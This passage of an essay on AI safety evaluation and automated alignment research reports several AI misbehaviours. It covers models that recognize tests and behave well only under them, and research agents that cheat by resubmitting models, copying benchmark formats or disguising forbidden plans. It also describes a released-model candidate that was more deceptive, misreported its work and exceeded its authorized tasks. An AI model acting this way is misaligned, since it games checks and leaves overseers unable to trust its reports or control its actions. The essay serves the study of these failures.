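Several proxies can also all fail for the same reason. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing each of five tests. If the tests are independent, its chance of passing all five is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that it can recognize all the tests and behave well in each. Its chance of passing all five is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0003, or just over 10%, about 300 times higher. A sixth test of the same kind would barely lower that chance. So another benchmark may add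 less than the number of existing ones suggests, unless it can fail in a different way.

### Automated researchers

AI agents can now do some safety research themselves, which may increase the advantage of problems where progress can be scored. The best evidence is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a post by Chen, Wen and Kirchner on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog. Their paper has a narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

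The researchers chose ten failures that others had already studied widely, including deception, flattery (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks. For each, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents read the literature, proposed ways to train a small open model, and tested them with about 30 minutes of training per attempt. A separate program scored each result on three to five benchmarks and rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at general tasks such as maths.

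The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves. If a model starts at 0.6 on a benchmark whose maximum is 1 and training raises it to 0.8, the method scores 0.5. The program combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* scores together and takes the *n*th root. A method that scored 0.5 on two benchmarks and zero on a third therefore scored zero overall, so agents could not succeed by working on one benchmark alone.

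For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large, and to most of the conversations in which an AI auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour. When the agents optimized only one benchmark, their methods did not generalize. So higher scores can reflect improvement beyond the tests themselves, at least when several varied tests agree.

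Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so it is subject to the optimizer's curse.

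The agents also cheated. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In most cases, an agent had resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. Others had copied the format of a benchmark into the training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as best came from cheating. But the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which also approved their code and confirmed the cases of cheating. The agents and their overseers may share blind spots, so the true rate could be higher.

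In a test closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, that version scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. However, Sonnet 5 had been optimizing for that same audit, and nobody tested whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

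### Whether automation will favour problems with a score

Chen and colleagues say that without a benchmark, their agents have nothing to optimize. They expect some dangerous failures to lack benchmarks, because the failures are new or seemed too minor in weaker models for anyone to build a test. Other failures may appear only when an agent works for days, which would make each experiment slow and expensive.

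An earlier experiment shows how much having a score can help. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements, much as people may one day have to supervise AIs more capable than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

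Wen and colleagues chose this problem because a computer could grade the results, which they say is not true of most alignment research. Even so, on a set of maths problems, the agents noticed that the most common answer was often correct, which let them score well without solving the intended problem. When the researchers tried one of the agents' best methods on a larger model with Anthropic's own training systems, it improved results by half a point, which could have been chance.

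They hope that automation will free people for vaguer and riskier work. That depends on how funders use the savings. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour, not counting the computers that train the models, and paid human researchers $150 an hour. Suppose a funder has $1.5 million, enough for 10,000 hours of human research, and splits it equally between problems with and without a score. If agents take over the 5,000 hours of scored work, its cost falls from $750,000 to $20,000. If the funder spends the savings on people, the hours on unscored problems can rise from 5,000 to about 9,900.

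A funder who chooses by results per dollar may do the opposite. Scored work now looks about 37 times cheaper, so the funder may spend the whole budget on it, buying 375,000 agent hours and no human research on unscored problems. An agent hour is not equivalent to a human hour, but the example shows that the same fall in cost can either reduce the bias toward measurable work or leave no funding for anything else.

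Wen and colleagues expect that the main difficulty will become designing evals that agents can optimize without exploiting their flaws. If so, spending more on evals could be the right response, because a good benchmark would turn a neglected problem into one that agents can work on. But the choice of benchmark would then decide which problems get most of the research, and nobody can check that choice with a score.

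Bowkis and colleagues call such judgements "fuzzy" tasks, where experts can reasonably disagree about what counts as a good answer. They worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding how much to infer about a much more capable model from a set of test results. Agents trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that people are least likely to notice. Automated research could then produce a large and convincing body of evidence that a dangerous system is safe, even if no agent was trying to deceive anyone. The researchers argue that this problem is worse in alignment than in most sciences, where later experiments expose earlier errors. In alignment, a mistake may come to light only after a company has deployed a dangerous system.

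### A test that stopped a release

The strongest evidence for the value of evals is that they have changed a major decision. In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had fallen short on staying within its scope and describing its work to users.

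Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the new model was better at finishing complex tasks and less likely to stop early. A company that looked only at results for users would have had good reason to release it. The tests gave OpenAI a figure for a harm that might otherwise have gone uncounted, which is what Open Philanthropy's staff member had hoped evals would do.

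OpenAI also faced other pressures. Releasing a model known to exceed its authority would have been unusually embarrassing so soon after the Hugging Face attack, and the same test results might have had less effect a year earlier. The case also doesn't show that grants for benchmarks were effective, because the evaluations may have been OpenAI's own. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* says that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, but that the original report didn't name them.

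OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) cites GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of the company holding back a model that needs more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI says it now requires safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use, and stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Although this is OpenAI's description of its own conduct, the delay did happen.

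The delay was also short. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out nearly two months after OpenAI scrapped the earlier version, GPT-6.1. OpenAI, as quoted by Zvi, said the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. A similar failing was one of the reasons OpenAI had not released GPT-6.1. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra anyway, with tighter monitoring.
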